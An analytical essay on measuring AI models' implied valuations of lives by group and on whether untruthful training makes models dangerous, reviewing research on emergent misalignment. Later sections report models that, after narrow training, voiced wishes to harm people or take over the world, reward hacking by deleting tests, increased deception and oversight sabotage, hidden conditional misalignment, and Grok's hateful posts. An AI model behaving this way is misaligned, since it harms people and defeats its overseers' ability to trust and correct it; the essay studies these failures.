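Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, introduced the method. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. They proceed in five steps:

1. They describe two outcomes to a model, such as saving some number of people from one country or another number from a second country, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. The model has to reply "A" or "B".
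2. They ask again with the options in reverse order and combine the answers. A model that always picks A then counts as having no preference.
3. They give each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that the formula below matches the model's choices as closely as possible.
4. For each group, they fit a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of its members.
5. They find the numbers at which two groups' curves reach the same utility.

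The formula in the third step is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the gap between the utilities into a probability. With no gap, the probability is 50 per cent. The curve in the fourth step is

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people saved. The intercept b is the utility of saving one person, because ln 1 is zero, and the slope a measures how much the number of people matters. On this curve, going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200.

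Suppose two groups both have a slope of 1, with intercepts of 3 and 0. Saving one person from the first group then has a utility of 3. Saving N people from the second has a utility of ln N, which reaches 3 when N is e³, or about 20. The model's choices imply that one life in the first group is worth about 20 in the second.

The slope affects this result as much as the intercepts do. When two groups have the same slope, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in intercepts (b) divided by the slope (a), so a slope of 2 would have given a rate of only 4.5. A high rate can therefore mean that a model strongly prefers one group, or that the number of people has little effect on its choices. If the slope were 0.2 and the intercepts 0.6 apart, the rate would again be 20, but with a spread of 1 for every outcome, the model would choose the favoured group only 66 per cent of the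 time when the numbers were equal.

If the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many lives are at stake, which a single published rate doesn't show. For example, with curves of ln N + 3 for the first group and 1.5 ln N for the second, one person in the first group is worth about seven in the second, but a hundred are worth only about 159, or 1.6 each.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the curve often fits very well and that large models choose consistently. Among 500 outcomes of many kinds, the largest models had a less than 1 per cent chance of preferring one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The choices are therefore unlikely to be random, but a model can answer a questionnaire consistently without acting on the same preferences elsewhere.

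### GPT-4o and nationality

The best-known result concerns GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model whose choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. The implied value of a life was highest for Nigeria, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. This ranking is almost the reverse of the countries' order by average income, and the value for Nigeria was about 20 times that for the United States. Mazeika and colleagues call such results "deeply ingrained biases" and note that the same model may deny any preference when asked directly.

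"Utility Engineering" also concluded that GPT-4o was selfish, because it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. That conclusion depends on how the model understood the word "you". When a critic tried a small version of the test on the related GPT-4o mini, it valued wellbeing given to "you" much less if a note said that "you" meant an AI assistant. Without the note, the model may not have taken "you" to mean an AI.

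### Tests by race and sex

In October 2025 Arctotherium, a pseudonymous blogger, applied a similar method to then-new models. The table shows how many white lives were worth one life from another group, judging by each model's choices.

| Model | White lives per Black life | White lives per South Asian life |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | About 20 | About 20 |
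| Grok 4 Fast | About 1 | About 1 |

Like GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 valued every group roughly equally except white people. Most models also preferred saving women to saving men. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man at about two thirds of a woman, and GPT-5 Mini valued one woman at more than four men. Only Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across both race and sex. Arctotherium suspects that its developer, xAI, did this deliberately, and asked the company to publish how. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

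Arctotherium has a political point of view. He calls the Claude models "extremely woke", and one of his tests compared immigrants with agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Readers also can't check his background, because he writes under a pseudonym. But Mazeika and colleagues published their code, so anyone who doubts the numbers can rerun the test.

The immigration test also casts doubt on what the method measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens" second to last. Both terms describe the same people, so at least part of the ranking must reflect the tone of the labels. The same could be true of "white" and "Black", since political writing uses those words in different ways.

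### Rewording, a neutral option and reasoning

The critic who questioned the word "you" also reran the nationality and religion tests on GPT-4o. The original question was which state of the world the model prefers, and a model could take this to mean which piece of news it would rather hear. News that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria is good, but the same news about an American is more worrying because it suggests that malaria has reached the United States. Someone who cared equally about both patients could therefore prefer the first piece of news. To remove this ambiguity, the critic stated in the question that saving one group meant the other would die.

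| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Cost spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | About 12 | About 2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

In the critic's tests, the groups stayed in the same order, but most of the inequality disappeared. Even with the original wording, the critic found that the model valued one Japanese life as much as about six American lives, compared with roughly ten in the paper.

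The paper's first author replied that the tests mention terminal illness, which exists in every country, so the news would not suggest an outbreak. The author added that describing the patients as people "who would otherwise die" had changed the results little. But the author said that spelling out the deaths describes different states of the world, and would not expect a model to value those identically. This last reply is reasonable, but it means that the rate applies only to one wording of the question. Saying that GPT-4o would trade ten Americans for one Japanese person sounds like a claim about choosing who lives, and the critic's wording is closer to that choice.

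Another objection is that the model had no way to answer that the lives were equal. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose "No preference" in every comparison. When they removed that option, leaving a four-point scale, an unequal ranking returned.

The first author defends forced choices by arguing that they can also show indifference. An indifferent model will pick at random or always pick A, and either way its choices will balance out when each pair is shown in both orders. GPT-4o's forced choices didn't balance out, so it evidently has some tendency to favour certain countries. The neutral option lets it answer without acting on that tendency.

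That tendency could be just a tie-breaker. A person who believes that all lives are equal might always save ten people in a poorer country over ten in a richer one, but would still save twenty people over ten wherever they lived. An exchange rate of ten to one implies a preference strong enough to outweigh a large difference in numbers. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their results don't show how strong the preference was.

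The first author has also reported that rates move much closer to 1 when a model reasons before it answers, and compares the quick answers to human snap judgements. This matters because people would probably let a model reason before it advised on life and death. But a company may switch reasoning off to save time or money, and reasoning doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In some résumé experiments, models wrote neutral-sounding justifications for biased choices.

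### The values dashboard

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* gives more recent models forced choices, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The choices are between named people, companies or countries instead of numbers of lives. For each pair of people, the model must choose which one it would rather work for, which it would rather see gain influence, which it trusts more to do the right thing, and which it cares about more. The questions about countries cover only influence and trust.

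The model gives a brief reason and then its choice, once for each order of the two names. The researchers give every name a strength s so that

P(A chosen over B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

fits the choices as well as possible. They then convert the strengths to Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use:

Elo = 1500 + 400 × s / ln 10

A gap of 400 points means the model favours one name over the other at odds of ten to one, while a gap of 70 points means odds of only about three to two. The size of the gap therefore matters more than which name ranks higher.

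Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built the dashboard, report clear differences in whom the models favour, trust and want to see succeed. These differences are compatible with valuing lives equally. Most people trust some politicians more than others but would still want an ambulance to reach all of them equally fast. A model could welcome Norway's influence more than Nigeria's and still give a Nigerian life at least as much weight as a Norwegian one. Only the question about whom the model cares about more comes close to being about people's worth.

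The method also has some of the weaknesses that critics found in the exchange rates. The models cannot choose a tie, and they answer with extended reasoning switched off, although they write a short reason first. The researchers drop refusals from the count, so if a model declined 90 of 100 comparisons involving a certain senator, her rating would depend on only the other ten. The dashboard also ranks sports and Pokémon, which illustrates that forced choices can produce a ranking of almost anything, including things that users have no reason to worry about. The Center for AI Safety does publish the choices and the reasons behind them, so critics can look for these problems in the data.

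### Whether hidden preferences affect a model's writing

A hidden preference matters more if it changes the work people ask a model to do. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for "covert political bias", differences in tone and effort a reader could not detect from a single answer. They matched 50 subjects associated with the left to 50 associated with the right, pairing, for example, gun control with Second Amendment rights, and asked models to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each one was. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack" on Islam, and instead criticised particular laws and extremist movements.

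A grader model scored the answers on two measures. For sentiment consistency, it compared the two answers in each pair for unequal rhetoric, such as hedging one side's successes while stating the other's flatly. Helpfulness consistency, despite its name, is the average helpfulness of all the answers, so a model that refused both sides equally would score badly.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
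|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 79% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 72% |

Adding Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness raised Opus 4.7's sentiment score to 51 per cent but lowered its helpfulness score to 52 per cent.

A model can score below 100 without being biased, because some of the pairs are poor counterparts, such as systemic racism and rugged individualism, or empathy and logic. A request for evidence that drug decriminalisation is good may also deserve a different answer from the same request about the war on drugs, if the evidence differs. But a model that criticises one religion at length and won't do the same for another fails a standard of even-handedness that its own developer might use.

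These scores don't show that hidden preferences cause slanted writing. Phan and colleagues also had models choose between US policies and placed the models on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 −5.0 and Grok 4.3 +3.0. Grok 4.3 was the closest of the three to the middle in its policy choices but the least consistent in its writing. Three models are too few to settle whether a model with moderate preferences will write evenly, but these results don't support that idea.

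Their training experiment provides better evidence of a connection. They took Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese model, and rewarded it for helpful answers and for political answers about midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. About 1,000 prompts raised its sentiment score from 21 to 62 per cent and its helpfulness score from 52 to 95 per cent. The researchers then measured its exchange rates between lives, which the training had not targeted. They summarised the rates for each category as

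distance from equality = average of |log₁₀ r| over the groups

where r is a group's exchange rate with a reference group, such as white people or political moderates. Equal valuation gives a distance of 0, and a rate of ten to one in either direction gives 1. The last two columns convert the distances back into typical rates.

| Category | Distance before | Distance after | Typical rate before | Typical rate after |
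|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1.58 | 0.52 | 38 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Political orientation | 1.45 | 0.68 | 28 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| Religion | 0.42 | 0.29 | 2.6 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Public figures | 1.55 | 1.18 | 35 to 1 | 15 to 1 |

Before training, Qwen valued every other racial group substantially below white people, the opposite of what Arctotherium found in most of the models he tested.

Practice in balanced writing also changed the model's choices about lives, so the two probably have something in common, such as the associations the model has learned for each group's name. But the experiment doesn't show that preferences affect later work, because it changed the model's writing and then measured its preferences. To show that, researchers would have to change a model's preferences between groups and then check whether its essays, advice or code changed too, and they would need to test more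 than one small model. A model trained as this one was also inherits any slant in the two examples that define the middle, which Phan and colleagues had another model write.

### What equal valuation requires

An exchange rate of 1 between all groups is the simplest standard of equal valuation, but a model can meet it and still show little concern for people. If two groups have the same curve, with a slope of only 0.1, and every outcome has a spread of 1, the exchange rate is exactly 1. Yet the model would choose saving a hundred people over saving one only 63 per cent of the time. A test of equal worth should therefore also check that the model places more value on saving more lives.

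A rate other than 1 is sometimes defensible. Many hospitals would give a scarce organ to a patient who could live another forty years rather than one who could live another two, though people disagree about whether this treats the two patients as equals. Counting years of life cannot explain GPT-4o's ranking, however, because Americans live much longer on average than Nigerians. Concern for disadvantaged people fits the ranking better, and someone with that concern might choose the poorer country when the numbers are equal. But a rate of 20 to one would mean letting nineteen people die to save one, which few people with that concern would accept.

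A different standard is that a model should refuse to rank lives at all. Immanuel Kant held that persons have dignity and not a price, and on that view even an exchange rate of 1 between lives puts a price on them. Refusing works well when a user asks whether Muslims or Christians are worth more, but badly when someone has to decide where to send medicine. If a shipment could save a hundred people in one country or ten in another, a model that tossed a coin would save 45 fewer people on average than one that chose the larger number. A model would also have to refuse consistently. If it declined to compare two nationalities but ranked immigrants against police officers, it would protect only some groups from comparison.

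The people a model affects have most reason to care about its actual decisions. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, recent models ranked patients waiting for emergency care without significant differences between demographic groups. This task is closer to a real decision than a choice between "A" and "B", because the models were given medical details. The audit doesn't prove that exchange rates are irrelevant to decisions, since nobody measured both in the same models. The original paper's first author argues that hypothetical preferences deserve attention anyway, since people would worry about a man who said he hated everyone from a certain country, even without evidence that he would hurt one of them.

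The analogy has some force, but such a man would usually express the same view however the question was worded. An unequal exchange rate is better treated as a reason to test a model's decisions than as proof that they are unfair. A tester could give the model a realistic task, such as dividing a budget between clinics, then swap the countries or races in the files while keeping the costs and medical needs the same. If the allocation changed with the countries or races, the model would be treating lives unequally, whatever its exchange rates were.

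This test also allows for legitimate partiality. A model that follows a health ministry's instruction to put its own country's residents first will have unequal exchange rates, but it should give residents the same degree of priority whichever country's ministry gives the instruction. If the model would let two foreigners die to save one Canadian when Canada's ministry asked, but would not do the same for a Ghanaian when Ghana's ministry asked, it would be valuing Canadian and Ghanaian lives unequally.

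## Claims that unfair or untruthful models are insane

Elon Musk argues that developers can drive a model insane by making it affirm falsehoods, and that a model built to seek the truth will be safer. He treats models' valuing some lives more than others as a symptom of this larger danger. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Grok was the only model that weighed lives equally, according to the transcript in Speak AI's *#2404*.

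### Musk's argument

Musk has promoted truth-seeking AI since at least 2023, when he announced plans for a "TruthGPT" as an alternative to ChatGPT, as Fortune (2023) reported. He made the argument more fully in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a politically correct AI "says things that it doesn't believe" because its developers have programmed it to lie or given it "axioms that are incompatible". He thinks this "can make it go insane and do terrible things".

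Musk's first example is HAL 9000, the computer that turns on a spaceship's crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from knowing about it, so it concluded that it should bring them there dead.

Musk's real-world example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew America's Founding Fathers and a pope as diverse women. Musk told Rogan that Gemini had the facts right but that its training rewarded diverse pictures and punished others. He also said that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, blamed another team at Google for the change. If that team only added an instruction to users' requests, the pictures are not evidence that anyone changed what the model represents as true.

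Musk then imagines a far more powerful model with the same priorities. SPORTbible quotes his claim that ChatGPT and Gemini once rated misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, as worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says a model whose top priority was preventing misgendering could eliminate all humans, since nobody would be left to misgender anyone. One that required diversity might kill straight white men. He concludes that "Rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI". In *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"*, the AI critic Gary Marcus welcomes this statement but wishes Musk would hold himself to it.

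These examples involve different faults. Gemini's depictions of popes are factually wrong. HAL's beliefs are accurate, but its orders conflict. The model that kills everyone to prevent misgendering has no conflicting orders, and it is correct that a world without people would contain no misgendering. It is dangerous because it has only one goal, and better knowledge of the world would make it more effective at pursuing it.

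Enforced diversity is also not always untruthful. An instruction to vary the race and sex of doctors in invented pictures makes no claim about any real doctor. The same instruction misleads when a user wants a picture of an actual pope. A developer could apply it to invented people but not to real ones, a distinction that Wang and colleagues' tests of difference awareness would reward.

### Three meanings of sanity

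"Insane" has no technical meaning for a language model, but people who use the word could have any of these standards in mind:

- Accurate beliefs: what the model treats as true matches the evidence.
- Coherent preferences: the model's choices fit together, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- Contained conduct: the model does not turn harmful in situations unrelated to anything its developer trained it to do.

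A model can have coherent preferences and still be grossly biased. Suppose it values one Norwegian as much as two Swedes, one Swede as much as two Danes, and one Norwegian as much as four Danes. These rates are consistent with each other, but they are unfair to Swedes and Danes.

A model can also be fair and incoherent. Suppose it compares job applicants two at a time and prefers whoever is better on at least two of three criteria. It ignores names, sex and race. Here are its scores for three applicants, where 3 is the best:

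| Applicant | Grades | Experience | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cara | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ann beats Ben on grades and experience, Ben beats Cara on grades and references, and Cara beats Ann on experience and references. The model therefore ranks Ann above Ben, Ben above Cara and Cara above Ann. It applies the same method to everyone, but that method doesn't determine who should get the job.

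Accuracy and harmless conduct also don't always occur together. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is wrong but harmless, while one that has detailed knowledge of chemistry may use it to help a poisoner. Musk predicts that false or contradictory beliefs will lead to harmful conduct, and researchers can test that.

The contradictions alone are a weak basis for the prediction, because language models learn from text full of contradictions and usually give sensible answers anyway. A program that reasoned strictly by classical logic could prove anything from "all popes were men" and "this pope was a woman", since a contradiction implies every statement, but language models do not work this way. Musk's own predictions also vary. In October 2026, the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported him saying that an AI with irreconcilable rules would get stuck, a much milder failure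 than HAL's.

### How bad training spreads

Better support comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model harmful in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after training GPT-4o on thousands of coding examples in which the assistant wrote programs with security flaws and did not mention them. When asked about unrelated topics, the model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a computer security class, so the flaws alone cannot explain it.

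Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate of misaligned answers, GPT-4o's 20 per cent, comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was only 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein also wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, but the same model trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

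They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-source models. In GPT-4o, deception increased the most, by 23 percentage points. Only two of the 12 open-source models became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Larger models tended to be more susceptible. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models became less aligned after training on insecure code. These results give some support to Musk's fear that the problem will grow as AI becomes more powerful.

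The effect is easier to prevent than talk of insanity suggests. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so a developer could often stop training in time. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment after training on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the spread is predictable. In all twelve settings tested, the trained model gave more harmful answers to questions that the original model had represented internally as more similar to the training examples.

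A model that seems cured of misalignment may still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. They passed ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers when their instructions resembled those for a coding assistant.

### Training on false facts

Insecure code is harmful but not exactly false, so it tests Musk's premise only indirectly. OpenAI's paper reports a more direct test, in which models trained on incorrect advice in several fields became broadly misaligned, including models without any safety training. Subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice. However, bad advice can hurt the person who follows it, so the models may have learned from its harmfulness as well as its falsehood.

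*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tests this most directly. It collected 20 facts about recent events from Wikipedia and kept the 12 for which the model strongly favoured the true outcome before training. It then created three sets of training examples about each event. One gave the true outcome, and the other two presented the same false outcome in different ways. One of the false sets included instructions to answer as if the false outcome were true and never to admit that it was false. Training on either false set induced misalignment, but the degree differed, so the way a developer presents a falsehood affects how misaligned the model becomes.

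This is good evidence for one part of Musk's argument. Training a model to contradict what it treats as true, and to hide that it is doing so, risks changing how it behaves elsewhere. Such training resembles HAL's order to hide the monolith from the crew.

However, the result fits the advice not to train a model against its beliefs better than the advice to train it on the truth, and the two can conflict. *Knowingly Wrong* notes that a correct update looks the same as a false fact to a model if it contradicts what the model learned earlier. If a model confidently expects one candidate to have won an election that the other actually won, teaching it the real result could carry some of the same risk as teaching another model a lie. Training a model on a falsehood it already accepts would not create this conflict.

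### Training on a view of fairness

Musk's other premise is that enforced diversity has these effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested a similar claim in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of answers, each set covering a single subject. One set contained workplace advice that emphasized diversity, equity and inclusion, such as advising a manager whose female employees left at higher rates to treat this as an urgent systemic problem. Other sets contained left-leaning or right-leaning answers about economics or business.

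A grader model then scored the trained models' answers about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows how far the average score moved from the original model's.

| Training data | Number of examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace advice focused on diversity | 50 | 0.152 to the left |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
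| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |

Fifty answers about personnel policy were enough to change how a model wrote about unrelated political subjects. The model also endorsed disruptive direct action against fascists. A company that trained a model only to advise its managers would probably not expect this, so Musk has some reason to worry about such data.

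The effect can also occur with subjects other than diversity and without false training data. Training on right-leaning economics answers, which the researchers had checked were factually defensible, moved the model further than the diversity advice did. On questions designed to elicit extreme right-wing views, its extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model trained on left-leaning economics went from 0.11 to 0.37 on the left-wing questions. In another test, which used texts published by think tanks, the share of highly extreme answers rose from 0.4 per cent to 24.7 per cent after training on right-wing texts and to 5.1 per cent after training on left-wing ones. The two collections differed in size and subject, so these results don't allow a fair comparison between left and right.

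False training data did more damage. Graham and colleagues trained one model on pseudoscientific advice about food safety and then gave it messages from users with dangerous delusions. Its score for challenging the delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.10, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 16 percentage points. Tone alone can also do some harm, since training on accurate food advice in the voice of a wellness magazine lowered the score to 0.58.

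None of this shows that training a model to treat people equally makes it harmful elsewhere. The diversity advice taught one contested view of fairness rather than equal treatment. The effects were also smaller in the open-source Gemma 3, and GPT-4.1 is an old model that does not reason before it answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues' experiment with balanced political writing is closer to training for neutrality, and it had the welcome side effect of making the model's implied valuations of lives more equal. But training for balance can also have unintended effects. Even Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right.

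Musk also suspects that neutral answers can hide a bias. He told Rogan that Gemini's old priorities were still in its programming and that it had just learned not to reveal them. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) similarly found that post-training had made one family of models answer neutrally but had not removed the internal patterns that distinguish partisan positions, and that amplifying those patterns could reverse a model's stance. The neutrality is therefore fragile, but this doesn't make the answers lies, because a model needs some internal record of what each party thinks to describe both.

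### Grok's own record

Grok is the obvious test of whether a developer that puts truth first gets a safer model. In February 2025, it told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, which xAI's chief engineer called a "really terrible and bad failure", according to Fortune (2025). The technology site techyes describes one fix that month that stopped Grok from saying the two men deserved to die, and another that stopped it from saying they spread misinformation. The second fix is hard to reconcile with truth-seeking, since it kept Grok from stating a conclusion that embarrassed its owner. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt in violation of the company's "core values".

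Musk has also overruled Grok on matters of fact. The New World reports that when Grok answered that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, Musk called this "objectively false" and promised to work on it. He then asked users of X for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train the model on. PolitiFact found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Training Grok on those replies would have been a version of the experiment in *Knowingly Wrong*.

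On 8 July 2025, Grok attacked Jews in posts on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that xAI deleted most of the more offensive posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. A few days later the company apologised and blamed a software update, separate from the underlying language model, that for 16 hours had made Grok liable to echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

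Grok later failed in other ways. Gizmodo reported that Grok chose Musk when asked to name the single greatest person in modern history. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that Grok has also created sexual images of adults without their consent and explicit images of children.

A defender of Musk can reply that these episodes show a failure to build a truth-seeking model, not that such a model would be dangerous. That is fair, but users have to rely on the model xAI runs, so the promise of truth-seeking is less useful to them. xAI's explanations for the May and July 2025 episodes also do not fit Musk's theory of what goes wrong. The company blamed changes to the instructions and software around the model, and neither explanation involves a developer forcing it to affirm progressive falsehoods.

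### Whether seeking the truth is enough

The best support for Musk's claim is nonpolitical. Experiments show that the effects of training on wrong answers can spread and can stay hidden in ordinary tests, and that large models may be more vulnerable. Developers sometimes train on wrong answers by accident. According to Ifeng, Musk found in Grok's training records that a grading program had marked some correct answers as wrong, and that the model then kept searching for an answer that would pass. He compared its written reasoning to that of someone answering with a gun to their head.

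Patel had raised a similar problem in their interview. A model rewarded for solving problems can collect the reward by cheating, for example by deleting the test that its program was supposed to pass. OpenAI's paper found that learning to cheat on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it increased deception and attempts to sabotage human oversight. A model with no political correctness could still have this problem.

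Musk answered that "Reality is the best verifier", because nobody can fool the laws of physics. A rocket engine designed by a model either works or does not. Patel replied that a model could be right about physics and still lie to the people who oversee it. A test firing would not show whether the model had told the engineers everything it knew about the engine's flaws. Honesty with people is therefore a separate aim that a truth-seeking model also needs.

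Even an honest model needs some reason to treat people well, and Musk thinks curiosity would provide one. He expects an AI trying to understand the universe to want to see how humanity develops, since people are more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that the AI might be able to turn people into something even more interesting. Musk said that wiping out humanity would destroy a great deal of information for a tiny gain in the number of robots. That gives the AI a reason to keep some humans alive, but not to respect their wishes or treat them fairly. A biologist, for example, can find mice fascinating and still experiment on them. Musk also does not claim that an AI would necessarily stick to its mission.

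### How fairness relates to sanity

Unfair treatment is also a failure of sanity when it rests on a mistake, such as underestimating how well women will do a job. But some disputes about fairness are about values, such as whether an employer should compensate for a group's disadvantages. Two models could give the same answer to every factual question and still differ on that one without either being out of touch with reality.

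Unfairness can also be evidence of incoherence, if a model breaks a principle that it otherwise follows. Suppose a model says that nationality should not affect who gets medical care, but ranks patients differently when a tester changes only their nationality. A model that openly favoured its own country's citizens would give the same ranking without contradicting its principles, so the tester cannot tell from the ranking alone whether a model is incoherent.

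Unfairness is a stronger warning of other harmful conduct when it appears suddenly. Schreiber and Goldstein test for eight kinds of misalignment, including explicit discrimination, violence and deception. If a model begins to insult an ethnic group after its developer trained it to write code, the training has probably changed more than how it writes code, and the developer should look for other harms. A small, stable gap in how a model scores résumés gives much less reason to expect violence or deception, although applicants who lose interviews because of it still have grounds to complain.
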